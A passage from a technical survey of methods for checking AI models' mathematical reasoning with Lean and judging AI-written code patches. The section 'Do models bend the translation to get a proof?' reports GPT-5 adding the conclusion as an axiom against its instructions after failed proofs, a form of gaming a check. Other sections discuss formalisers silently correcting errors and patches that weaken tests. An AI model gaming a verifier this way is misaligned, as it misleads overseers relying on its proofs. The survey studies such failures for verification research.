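| Best of five, Lean states only | 55.1 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best of five, Shepherd reward model | 58.1 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best of five, Shepherd and ArmoRM reward models | 59.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Best of five, Safe | 60.0 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
| At least one of the five correct | 70.8 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

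Selecting solutions by their Lean states alone works better than chance but not as well as using Shepherd, which makes a one-shot check. Safe beats Shepherd by 0.6 to 2.7 points. Some of that gain comes from combining two scores, because adding ArmoRM, another reward model, to Shepherd also helps. Safe beats that pair by 0.4 points for Llama (two problems out of 500) and 2.3 points for DeepSeek-Math.

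To test the prover, Liu and colleagues collected the 30,809 Lean statements that GPT-4o wrote for Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 training problems. The prover proved 81.2% of them. The rate was lowest in geometry (72.3%), which supplied only 873 of the statements. These percentages exclude steps that GPT-4o failed to formalise, so the prover proved a smaller share of all steps.

On average, a step took 1.02 formalisation attempts and 6.97 proof attempts, or about eight model queries, compared with one for a reward model. Capping the search at eight proof attempts instead of 16 cut the total to about four queries and still proved more than 80% of the statements. However, for the weakest solver, Llama 3.0, Liu and colleagues found that generating more solutions and scoring them with a reward model may be a better use of compute.

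### Checking steps during the reasoning

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks steps while the model is still reasoning. The model can pause at a step on which the solution depends and send it to a checking tool. There, an 8-billion-parameter model translates the step into Lean, and Lean compiles the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, which catches malformed statements. The tool then translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language, and a language model compares the result with the original step. This comparison should expose a missing condition such as 0 < x. If either test fails, the tool translates the step again, making up to four attempts in total.

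A second 8-billion-parameter model then looks for a proof of the statement and, in parallel, a proof of its negation, with up to four attempts. The reasoning model receives the result and can build on the step if it was proved or revise its reasoning if it was disproved. If neither search succeeds, the model receives a warning that Lean did not confirm the step, and it can recheck the step in words or try another approach. HERMES also stores proved steps and adds the three most relevant ones to each new statement as hypotheses, so later steps can use an earlier proof that x is positive, for example.

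The table gives results for DeepSeek-V3.2. CollegeMath contains university-level problems, and HARDMath2 is the hardest of the four sets. The version of Safe in the table uses the same newer translator and prover as HERMES.

| Accuracy with DeepSeek-V3.2 (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | CollegeMath | HARDMath2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution, unchecked | 95.8 | 50.0 | 79.8 | 25.6 |
| Best of five, Skywork reward model | 97.4 | 53.3 | 80.4 | 30.8 |
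| Best of five, Safe | 96.6 | 60.0 | 80.1 | 30.3 |
| One solution with HERMES | 98.4 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 33.6 |

Ospanov and colleagues report a 40% improvement on AIME 2025, which is the relative gain from 50.0% to 70.0%, or from 15 to 21 of the 30 problems. Their average gain of 23% over unchecked solutions is also relative, and low starting scores inflate it. For instance, Qwen3-8B's score on HARDMath2 rose from 4.3% to 6.6%, a relative gain of more than 50%.

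The gain over one-shot scoring is smaller with the other two solvers. On AIME with o3-mini, HERMES reached 86.7% and Skywork 83.3%, a difference of one problem. With Qwen3-8B, they tied at 30.0%. But Skywork chose from five solutions and HERMES wrote only one, so HERMES used four to six times fewer reasoning tokens than the best-of-five methods. Most of its claimed 80% reduction in computation must come from this difference, since writing one solution instead of five is already an 80% reduction. Ospanov and colleagues estimate that the total computation, including the translator and prover, is close to that of a single unchecked solution.

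With 20 or more solutions from Qwen3-8B, two reward methods, ArmoRM and the updated Safe, outperformed HERMES but used roughly 28 times as many tokens. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, none of the reward methods matched HERMES, even with 60 solutions.

The ablations suggest that proof search matters a good deal. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 20 of the 30 AIME problems with the full system, 18 without the store of proved steps, and 15 when Lean's built-in solvers replaced the prover model. Testing a version in which the model pauses at the same steps and rechecks them in words would also help show how much of the benefit comes from Lean.

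A prover can't make up for a badly translated step by searching longer. On HARDMath2, with one translation attempt per step, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored between 15% and 17% whether the prover had one attempt or 16. With four attempts at each stage, it scored 30.3%.

DeepSeek-V3.2 called the tool 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME. The prover proved 87% of the formalised steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME, though human reviewers judged 14% and 20% of the translations in their samples unfaithful. Geometry was the most common topic among the 50 undecided steps the team examined from each benchmark. Mathlib has about 5,800 declarations in geometry, compared with more than 56,000 in algebra, so a prover has far less to build on in geometry.

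### Proving the final answer

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalises the whole problem together with the proposed answer, instead of separate steps. A reasoning model writes a solution. A second model turns the problem and the answer into one theorem, and a language model judge decides whether the theorem matches them. The judge's instructions forbid it to solve the problem, so it should accept a theorem that faithfully states a wrong answer. Another model tries to prove the theorem, using the written solution as a plan.

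When a proof fails, another judge decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the Lean code. If only the code is at fault, the prover tries again with Lean's error message. Otherwise, the reasoning model receives the failed proof and solves the problem again. Magenta doesn't try to prove the negation, so it relies on a model's judgement to decide that an answer is wrong.

If the error judge identifies the wrong part as faulty, the system wastes time but still can't finish without a proof. But if the statement judge passes an unfaithful theorem, the system can return a valid proof for a wrong answer. Leang and colleagues tested the effect of removing the statement judge on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, using a reduced budget. Without the judge, the system returned 11 proofs, five of them with wrong answers. With the judge and the same budget, it returned 19 proofs, all with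 correct answers.

One Magenta transcript shows the whole loop. An AIME problem asks how many functions from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} onto itself return every element to its place after six applications. K2-Horizon-7B, the smallest of the reasoning models, misread this as seven applications and answered 1. The formaliser kept the original condition, which produced the false theorem that exactly one function works for six applications. The prover instead submitted a proof for seven applications, where 1 is the right answer. Magenta runs Lean inside a wrapper called SafeVerify, which rejects any proof whose theorem differs from the accepted one, so this proof failed. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and on its second attempt K2-Horizon-7B counted the functions by their cycle structure and got 396.

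Instead of following that count, the Lean proof of the second answer checks all 720 rearrangements of six elements and counts those that qualify. The prompt had told the prover to avoid exhaustive computation unless the written solution used it. The proof establishes that 396 is correct, but it would have succeeded even if the written argument had contained an error.

Magenta correctly answered all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT tournament with each of four reasoning models. Without Magenta, K2-Horizon-7B scored 74%. In these comparisons, the model alone gives one answer per problem, while Magenta may solve each problem up to 32 times, write up to 512 statements per answer and try up to 4,096 proofs per statement. The problems also leave little room for improvement, since Claude Opus 5 got 92 of the 93 right with one answer each.

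Translation and proof search take much of that effort. In an audit on AIME 2026, 67% of the formaliser's statements compiled in Lean, and only 22% also passed the statement judge. The formaliser got a statement accepted on the first try for 42% of the problems, while the hardest needed about 120 tries. Successful prover runs took a median of about 300 internal calls and up to 3,000.

### The claim about the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

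Leang and colleagues also report that K2-Horizon-7B with Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO awards marks for the written argument, so a Lean proof that reaches the conclusion by a different argument isn't enough. The researchers noticed such mismatches between the prose and the Lean proofs, and added a final judge that rejects a solution unless both support the same conclusion.

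Both OpenAI's Codex and a former IMO medallist working independently graded the written solutions. Codex had the official marking scheme and several published solutions. The evaluation gives no scores from either marker, and the IMO's own markers were not involved.

The solution to Problem 1 is short enough to check by hand. The problem starts with 2,026 integers greater than 1 on a board. A move takes two numbers $m$ and $n$, both greater than 1, and replaces them with $\gcd(m,n)$ and $\operatorname{lcm}(m,n)/\gcd(m,n)$. The contestant must prove that exactly one number greater than 1 remains at the end, and that this number doesn't depend on the moves. The model proves the second part correctly. It takes any prime $p$ and lets $a$ and $b$ be the exponents of $p$ in $m$ and $n$. A move changes these to $\min(a,b)$ and $|a-b|$, which have the same greatest common divisor as $a$ and $b$. The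 greatest common divisor of all the exponents of $p$ on the board therefore never changes, so it equals the exponent of $p$ in the last number.

Problem 2 is harder to mark. The model rewrote the geometry problem in coordinates, and its solution depends on a long algebraic identity that it states without showing the expansion. Checking this by hand would be tedious, but Lean has a tactic for this kind of identity.

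Leang and colleagues call K2-Horizon-7B the smallest reported reasoning model to solve all six problems, but it is only one part of the system. The formaliser has 32 billion parameters, the prover 119 billion and the final judge 375 billion. The small model revises its solutions using what these larger models return, so some of the mathematical insight may have come from them.

The feedback clearly mattered, however. When the team sampled 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem without it, the system verified only one of the six problems. With feedback, it needed an average of 5.7 rounds of mathematical correction, according to the main text. That figure is uncertain because the main text's averages for AIME 2026 (five rounds for the small model, two for the larger one) appear in the appendix as maxima.

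### Training on what Lean accepts

The systems described so far run Lean whenever they check a solution. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) use Lean only to label training data for a verifier that reads ordinary prose. They gave a language model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, about 17,800 theorems to prove. The model wrote each step in both words and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean code worked. When the code failed at a step, they labelled the earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect.

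A failure in Lean doesn't always reflect an error in the mathematics, so a second model read the error messages and classified the failures. In a blind audit of the resulting labels, Claude Opus 5 found an error in only 27 of 47 proofs labelled incorrect, but disputed just one of 52 labelled correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the Lean code. Opus still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two largest remaining classes. The final set has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and a substantial share of its error labels may be wrong.

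Training on these labels helped anyway. The team trained one version of Qwen3-4B on them and another on PRM800K, a set of step labels by human annotators. On IMO-GradingBench, where a verifier decides whether an olympiad proof deserves full marks, guessing scores 50% on the team's measure. The untrained model scored 53.8%, the PRM800K version 57.0% and the LeanPRM version 66.4%. The LeanPRM version also scored higher than the PRM800K version on three other benchmarks, one of them LeanPRM's own, but lower on ProcessBench (74.9 to 83.0). Large commercial models that just read the olympiad proofs did much better, at 81% to 85%. The trained verifier checks a solution in one shot, which takes much less compute than a proof search, but it doesn't produce a proof to support its verdict.

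*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to decide rewards when a model trains on problems without an answer key. As in T3RL, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. If a single Lean check proves the candidate, solutions with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. Unlike T3RL's Python check, Lean can confirm a wrong answer only if the translation into Lean is unfaithful.

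If Lean finds no proof, the method penalises the most common answer and distributes rewards among the rest. Let $\alpha$ be the share of solutions with the most common answer, and $c$ a constant that sets the size of the penalty. For each other solution $i$, let $z_i$ be the share of the remaining minority solutions that agree with it, and $\bar z$ the average of these values. The rewards are

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the most common answer}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer}\end{cases}$$

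Suppose five of eight solutions answer 10, two answer 12 and one answers 15, and take $c=1$. Then $\alpha=0.625$, and the rewards are about −0.23 for each solution that answers 10, 0.49 for each that answers 12 and 0.18 for the one that answers 15. The rewards add up to zero. Equal rewards would give the training method, GRPO, nothing to learn from, and rewarding the majority answer without a proof could reinforce a common mistake.

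Chen and colleagues report that JURY-RL beat other methods that don't use answer keys on mathematics for three models, and roughly matched training on the correct answers. But the rule treats an undecided answer as probably wrong. In the example, if 10 is correct but the prover failed to prove it, training pushes the model towards 12. This is most likely in subjects such as geometry, where statements are hard to formalise and proofs are hard to find.

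## When the Lean statement differs from the claim

Lean checks only the formal statement, so a wrong claim can pass if the translation into Lean turns it into a true one. Human reviewers found unfaithful translations even in HERMES, which compares each translation with the original step.

### True theorems that prove too little

Some mismatches are easy to miss because Lean's notation looks like ordinary mathematics. Suppose someone claims that a shop can never make a loss, and a model translates the claim like this:

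```lean
theorem no_loss (revenue cost : ℕ) : 0 ≤ revenue - cost :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

ℕ is the set of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Nat.zero_le` is a library theorem that every natural number is at least zero. Lean accepts the proof. Since no natural number equals 3 − 5, Lean defines subtraction on ℕ to stop at zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal 0. The theorem holds for a shop that earns 3 and spends 5, but it doesn't rule out a loss. If we replace ℕ with ℤ, the integers, then 3 − 5 is −2 and the statement is false.

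A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses:

```lean
theorem impossible (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x < 2) (h₂ : 3 < x) : x = 100 := by
  exfalso
  linarith
```

No real number is both below 2 and above 3. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with "false", and `linarith`, which reasons about linear inequalities, proves that from the two hypotheses. The proof never uses the conclusion, so it would also prove x = 7. In a real file, the contradiction may be spread over six hypotheses about unfamiliar functions.

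### How a compiler can hide a student's mistake

Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built *LeanSide* for an undergraduate linear algebra course and measured its unfaithful translations separately for correct and wrong steps. A student types a proof or uploads a photo of one, and a language model splits it into small claims and writes each as a Lean statement. If the statement doesn't compile, the model gets the error message and tries again. A prover model then looks for a proof. Another model, which isn't given the student's text, translates the Lean statement back into ordinary language. The student sees this translation beside the original step, with a green mark if the prover found a proof.

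Students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions. Experts who knew the course judged 1,038 steps correct and 117 wrong. They found that LeanSide had translated 18 of the correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of the wrong ones (18.8%) unfaithfully, so it was about eleven times as likely to mistranslate a wrong step as a correct one.

The most common cause was a small slip such as a missing transpose. Suppose $A$ is a matrix with three rows and two columns. The product $A^{\mathsf T}A$ exists and is symmetric, but $AA$ doesn't exist, because the number of columns in the first factor must equal the number of rows in the second. A student who forgets the transpose writes that $AA$ is symmetric. In Lean, a matrix's dimensions are part of its type, so the compiler rejects the statement about $AA$ as malformed. The translating model reads the error message and adds the transpose. The prover then proves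 the corrected statement, and the student's wrong step is marked correct.

Guo and colleagues attribute 12 unfaithful translations to repairs of this kind. The model was instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but a faithful translation of a step with mismatched dimensions can never compile, and the loop keeps sending back translations that don't compile. A wrong sign, by contrast, usually gives a well-formed false statement, which the prover fails to prove. The loop therefore tends to remove the errors that Lean would have caught most easily. A better design might report the mismatched dimensions to the student, although it would have to distinguish the student's errors from the translator's mistakes in Lean. Other unfaithful translations came from vague steps, which the model turned into stronger claims than the student had intended.

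LeanSide mistranslated 40 of 1,155 steps, or 3.5%. This rate is a poor measure of false acceptance, which depends only on the wrong steps. A faithful translation of a false step gives a false statement, which Lean cannot prove. The experts found just one faithfully translated wrong step that passed. LeanSide had classified it as a repetition of a known fact and had not tried to prove it. Nearly all other false acceptances must come from the 22 wrong steps that LeanSide mistranslated. If Lean proved only the 12 repaired statements, the false acceptance rate would be about 10%, and if it proved all 22, about 19%. Mistranslating a correct step does less harm, since it usually causes at worst a false alarm that the student can dispute.

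Students caught many of the mismatches because they could compare LeanSide's wording with their own. They agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps, and in 11 revisions the silent repair helped them find their mistake. In three cases they missed an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was marked green and they were busy with steps that had error messages. An automated pipeline that uses only the verdict does not make this comparison.

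LeanSide's false rejections have other causes, such as a prover that fails on an unusual argument. The system rejected 40 (4%) of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully. But one rejected step fails a whole proof, and LeanSide marked 15 of 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete.

### Measuring unfaithfulness without reference translations

Expert review of every translation is slow. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) uses a prover to detect many unfaithful translations. Its 12,784 original reasoning steps come from solutions that human annotators had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 made a corrupted copy of each step, for example by changing a sign or dropping a coefficient. The translator under test formalises both versions, and a 7-billion-parameter prover then tries to prove each formal statement and its negation.

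If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of a corrupted step, the translator has removed one, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. The Lean kernel checks the proof in either case, so no model has to judge whether two statements mean the same thing. They combine the failures into one score:

$$\mathrm{UFLB}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{FNR}+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{AFFR}$$

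UFLB stands for "unfaithfulness lower bound". FNR is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted, and FPR is the share of corrupted steps whose translation it proved. AFFR is the share of all inputs, valid and corrupted, for which the translator produced no well-formed statement. The first two rates each cover half the inputs, so the formula halves them. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the prover refutes 4 valid steps and proves 30 corrupted ones, and the translator fails on 10 of the 200 inputs. The score is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.22, or 44 failures in 200 inputs.

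The true rate of unfaithfulness may be much higher. The formula counts no failure when the prover neither proves nor disproves a statement, or when the translation changes a step's meaning but not its truth value. A translator that wrote 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every corrupted one would get a perfect score of zero. The bound also holds only if the corrupted copies are wrong. Three language models judged 97.8% of them effective on average, and removing the doubtful ones changed no score by more than 0.01.

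Cornish and colleagues tested four models trained for formalisation, with seven or eight billion parameters, and four large general-purpose models. All four specialised models often corrected errors silently. Among them, Goedel was the best at translating valid steps into true statements but also made the most silent corrections. A likely reason is that developers train such models to produce statements that a prover can prove. The general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower overall scores than Goedel on all four datasets. However, the general-purpose models are much larger, and their prompt forbade corrections and showed false equations copied exactly, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to specialised training.

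The combined score can be a poor measure of how well a translator suits a verifier. A verifier can detect when a translator produces no usable statement and leave the step undecided, but it cannot detect a silent correction. Goedel has the best combined score of the specialised models because it rarely fails visibly, although it has the highest rate of silent correction, which leads to false acceptance.

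Some of the silent corrections resemble the two small theorems above. One corrupted step replaced $(n+1)(n+4)$ with $(n+2)(n+3)$ in the denominator of a fraction. Qwen Plus declared $n$ to be a natural number, and because division on ℕ rounds down, both fractions became 0 and the prover proved them equal. Another problem gave $3^x=5$ for a real $x$, and the corrupted step claimed that $3^{x+2}$ is 51 instead of 45. Kimina, a specialised model, declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the false conclusion followed.

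General-purpose models also wrote Lean statements that did not test the claim at all. GPT-5.2 translated a wrong statement about a segment's length as 12 = 12, and Claude Opus 4.7 used a corrupted formula as both a hypothesis and the conclusion.

Silent correction may be more common when the error is obvious. When Cornish and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's subtle corruptions with simple rule-based ones, Goedel's rate rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder datasets. A few rule-based corruptions leave the statement true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd", but this can explain only part of the rise, since the rates of the other three specialised models rose by at most 5 points.

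### Translating there and back

A verifier that checks new claims has no corrupted copies to compare, so it needs another way to test each translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translate a text into logic, back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using a different logic from Lean's. The comparison would be harder in Lean, because a prover would have to derive each statement from the other and might fail even if they are equivalent.

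Before any repair, the two versions were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a language model identified the translation that had gone wrong, and the system redid it and any later ones. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, these repairs raised the share of equivalent rules to about 85% in both areas.

Equivalence is limited evidence that the formal versions match the original rule, because the solver compares them only with each other. Suppose a rule forbids hunting at night except with a permit, and the first translation drops the exception. If that formula is then accurately translated into English and back, the second formula will also lack the exception, and the check will pass. The same is true of any error in the first translation when the last two are accurate. The method is useful to the extent that rules that are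 hard to translate the first time also cause errors the second time.

The data show a modest connection of this kind. A separate language model compared the original rules with their English reconstructions and found them unrelated or contradictory in 16% of cases where the formulas were equivalent and 29% where they were not. Amrollahi and colleagues also had one member of their team judge 25 formalisations without seeing the solver's verdict. This reviewer found a small fault in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. The other 8 failures were therefore false alarms, though such a small sample gives only a rough rate.

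### Numerical and vacuity checks

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical tests to language models' judgements. One model compares the Lean statement directly with its source. A second comparison uses back-translation, as HERMES does, but with comments first removed from the Lean code so that the translating model cannot copy a description of what the code was meant to do.

The numerical check converts the Lean statement into a program and evaluates it at sample points. If an identity has the wrong sign, the two sides will usually differ at the first point tried. The vacuity check looks for statements that are trivially true. It tries to prove the statement with a one-word tactic, and it reruns the original proof with the conclusion replaced by an arbitrary proposition. The proof of `impossible` above would still compile after this replacement, so it never depended on x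 being 100. The most likely cause is a contradiction among the hypotheses.

Mei and Douglas developed the vacuity check after a proof review exposed a failure of this kind. A reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function used in optics, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed a sequence that contained all the zeros in one quadrant in order of increasing real part. No such sequence exists because the quadrant contains zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero has the smallest real part. The proof still compiled, and every method in the study except the vacuity check passed the statement, including both comparisons by language models.

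The table compares the full set of checks with a single judgement by GPT-5.5. FLMF contains statements about special functions from Mei and Douglas's own formalisation project. Beyond Compilation and ProofNet contain graduate and undergraduate mathematics.

| | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong share of accepted statements, GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Wrong share of accepted statements, all checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
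| Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Correct statements flagged, all checks | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |

The full set rejects a statement if any check fails, so it was bound to accept fewer wrong statements and flag more correct ones. But strictness doesn't explain the whole improvement. LeanScorer, another method based on a language model, flagged more correct statements than the full set did on FLMF and ProofNet, but also accepted more wrong ones. The FLMF result is the least independent of the three, because that dataset includes past errors from the project that Mei and Douglas designed the checks for.

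The mechanical checks contributed little on some datasets. On ProofNet, the language models flagged 203 statements, and the numerical and vacuity checks added only five. Many of ProofNet's statements involve no computable quantities, and the dataset has no finished proofs on which to try a different conclusion. The numerical check contributed more on Beyond Compilation, where it flagged 41 statements that the dataset labels as correct. Expert review found a defect in every one.

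Most of those defects were in the source text, and the Lean version had copied them. For instance, one problem asks for a constant $C$ that makes a bound on a power series hold at every point of the unit disc. For the function $e^z$ and $m=1$, the bound becomes $|z|\le C|z|^2$, which no constant satisfies as $z$ approaches zero. The judges passed the translation because it matched the source.

A numerical check can show that a statement is false, but not that a true statement is weaker than the claim. If the check's program copies Lean's subtraction, `no_loss` will pass at every point. The check can also miss isolated exceptions between sample points, and it cannot handle most limits or infinite sums. The test with a substituted conclusion can miss contradictory hypotheses, because the proof may still use the original conclusion.

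### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

The errors so far can occur without any motive, but a model that writes both the statement and its proof could also change the statement to make its task easier. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows. The model writes the premises as Lean axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and then tries to prove or disprove the conclusion. Kim et al. define gaming as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof a faithful translation would not, whatever the model intended.

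Gaming was rare when a model wrote the translation and proof together. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed 124 wrong answers that came with valid proofs and judged the translation faithful in 95 and unfaithful in 29. A valid proof from faithful premises should give the right answer, so many of the 95 probably reflect faults in the puzzles. Kim and colleagues found seven puzzles with contradictory premises.

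The team also tried to provoke gaming by telling the model which answer to prove and hinting that a literal translation might not be enough. Translations were unfaithful in 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. The effect may be real, but the counts are small and rely on a judge that missed at least two unfaithful translations. The team checked only a sample of the right answers, so the results give less information about unfaithful translations that happened to produce them.

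The results changed when the model had to finalise its translation before proving it in a separate stage. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, although its instructions forbade this. In 59 of the 105 cases the team analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. This tended to happen after failed proof attempts, when the model was responding to compiler errors, much as LeanSide's translator did. Comparing the files from the two stages immediately shows the added axioms.

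DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, which already contained its errors. One puzzle states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The premises don't directly connect a win in a place with a win at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and the proof trivial. Comparing the files could not reveal this error, and the judge missed it too. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", so it did not present the result as a proof. Both models date from 2025, and the study is weak evidence of how newer models would behave, especially after training that rewards accepted proofs.

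### What to inspect in an accepted file

Anyone who relies on a file that Lean has accepted still has to read the theorem and every definition it uses. A misleading definition can make an absurd theorem true:

```lean
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := 1 < n

theorem prime_91 : IsPrime 91 := by
  unfold IsPrime
  norm_num
```

This file defines a prime as any number greater than 1, so 91 counts as prime even though it equals 7 × 13. Definitions from Mathlib are safer because many people have reviewed and used them, although the reader still has to know, for example, how subtraction on ℕ works.

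The Lean command `#print axioms prime_91` lists every axiom on which the theorem `prime_91` depends, including those it inherits from other theorems. Proofs built on Mathlib normally use at most the three standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If a proof relies on an unproved placeholder, even in a distant lemma, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any other axiom needs an explanation. In the logic puzzles, where every premise is an axiom, the reader has to compare each axiom with the English text.

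The list is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the file or with Lean's settings. Lean's reference manual recommends rechecking the compiled proofs with the kernel, which catches some bugs and some dishonest proofs. When the author may be trying to mislead, it recommends the tool Comparator. The reader first states the theorem, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, exports it, checks it with the kernel outside that environment, and confirms that it proves the trusted theorem using only permitted axioms. Independent checkers such as nanoda, written in Rust, can also check an exported proof, which guards against bugs in Lean's own kernel. Comparator cannot check the trusted file against the original claim, so whoever writes that file must translate the claim correctly.

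## Checking software with tests and proofs

A patch is a set of changes to a program's source code. When an AI agent proposes a patch for a reported bug, a verifier must decide whether it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. The verifier can read the patch once and give a verdict, explore the rest of the repository without running it, or write tests and run them. Researchers often compare these methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with tests and the fix that the project's developers accepted. A patch counts as correct if it passes the tests written for the fix and all the tests that passed before the patch was applied.

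### Exploring a repository without running it

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a web framework. Its two-digit year format failed for years before 1000, so a patch had to make the year 476 print as "76". One patch used `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which crashes because Django's `dateformat.py` defines its own `format` function that expects a date. Python's built-in `format` would have turned 476 into "0476", and the patch would have kept the last two characters. Another patch produced "76" with a different formula, and a model that reasoned freely judged the two patches equivalent. A verifier can find the error by looking up the definition of `format`, without running any code.

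The main experiment used 200 patches from an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. Half had passed the tests and half had failed. The verifier compared each patch with the developers' fix and predicted whether both would give the same test results. In the agentic modes, it had up to 100 steps to search and read files, including the tests. It could write and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the repository's code.

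| Accuracy on the same 200 patches (%) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single call with the bug report and patches | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Single call, plus the full text of the changed files | 82.0 | 87.5 |
| Exploring the repository | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Exploring the repository with a reasoning template | 91.5 | 93.0 |

Exploration alone helped very little. With it, Opus judged two more patches correctly than in a single call, but one fewer than when it was given the changed files. Sonnet judged five more correctly than when it was given those files. Adding the template let Opus judge another 12 patches correctly and Sonnet another 14, and roughly doubled the number of steps. The template makes the model write down what each patch changes, trace each test through both versions of the code, and state the expected result before it concludes. Ugare and Chandra call the completed template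 a certificate, but no program checks it the way Lean's kernel checks a proof.

They didn't try the template in a single call on this task, so the table can't show whether the template needs exploration to work. They did try it both ways on another task, finding the faulty lines in Java programs. The published percentages imply that when Opus received all the code at once, it located 23 of 36 bugs with the template and 20 without it. When Opus explored the code, it located 31 of 43 with the template and 26 without. The template seems to help in either case, though these samples are small. On a larger set of 90 bugs, it helped Opus and slightly hurt Sonnet.

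Another test used 170 pairs of patches chosen to be hard to tell apart. The reported percentages imply that 100 pairs were equivalent and that in the other 70 only one patch passed the tests. With the template, the number of equivalent pairs that Opus wrongly called different fell from 22 to 7, but the number of real differences it missed fell only from 15 to 12. When a verifier compares patches with a known fix, missing a difference usually means accepting a bad patch, so the template reduced false rejections much more than false acceptances.

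Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the remaining errors on the 200 patches. The model sometimes assumed what a function did without following the code to the end. When it couldn't read an outside library's source, it guessed what the functions did from their names. It also sometimes found a real difference but wrongly dismissed it as irrelevant to the tests. Running the tests would settle all three kinds of error.

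This method also needs a correct patch to compare with, so it is suitable for training on old bugs but not for judging the first fix to a new bug. In training, it could save the work of setting up every project to run.

### Turning the repository into a checklist

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, don't need a known fix. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a list of criteria for a good patch, usually about 20. They cover where the changes should be, what the bug report requires, whether the patch cheats (for example by weakening tests), and how the code should behave when it runs. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads each patch and gives $s_i=1$ for a criterion it meets and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

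$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The exploration happens once per bug, and each patch then needs only one-shot checks against the list. Raghavendra and colleagues generated 16 patches for each of the 500 bugs with two open-weight models and used each verifier to choose one.

| Bugs fixed by the chosen patch (%) | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
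| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| One-shot score from reading the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Criteria written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| At least one of the 16 correct | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The criteria beat the one-shot score by 3.5 points with Qwen3-32B and 4.0 points with Qwen3-Coder. When Sonnet wrote the criteria from the bug report alone, without seeing the repository, the scores fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B but only 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. Much of Qwen3-Coder's gain may therefore come from using a checklist at all, since these criteria still beat its one-shot score by 2.6 points. The standard error of each result is about 2 points, though all the methods chose from the same patches.

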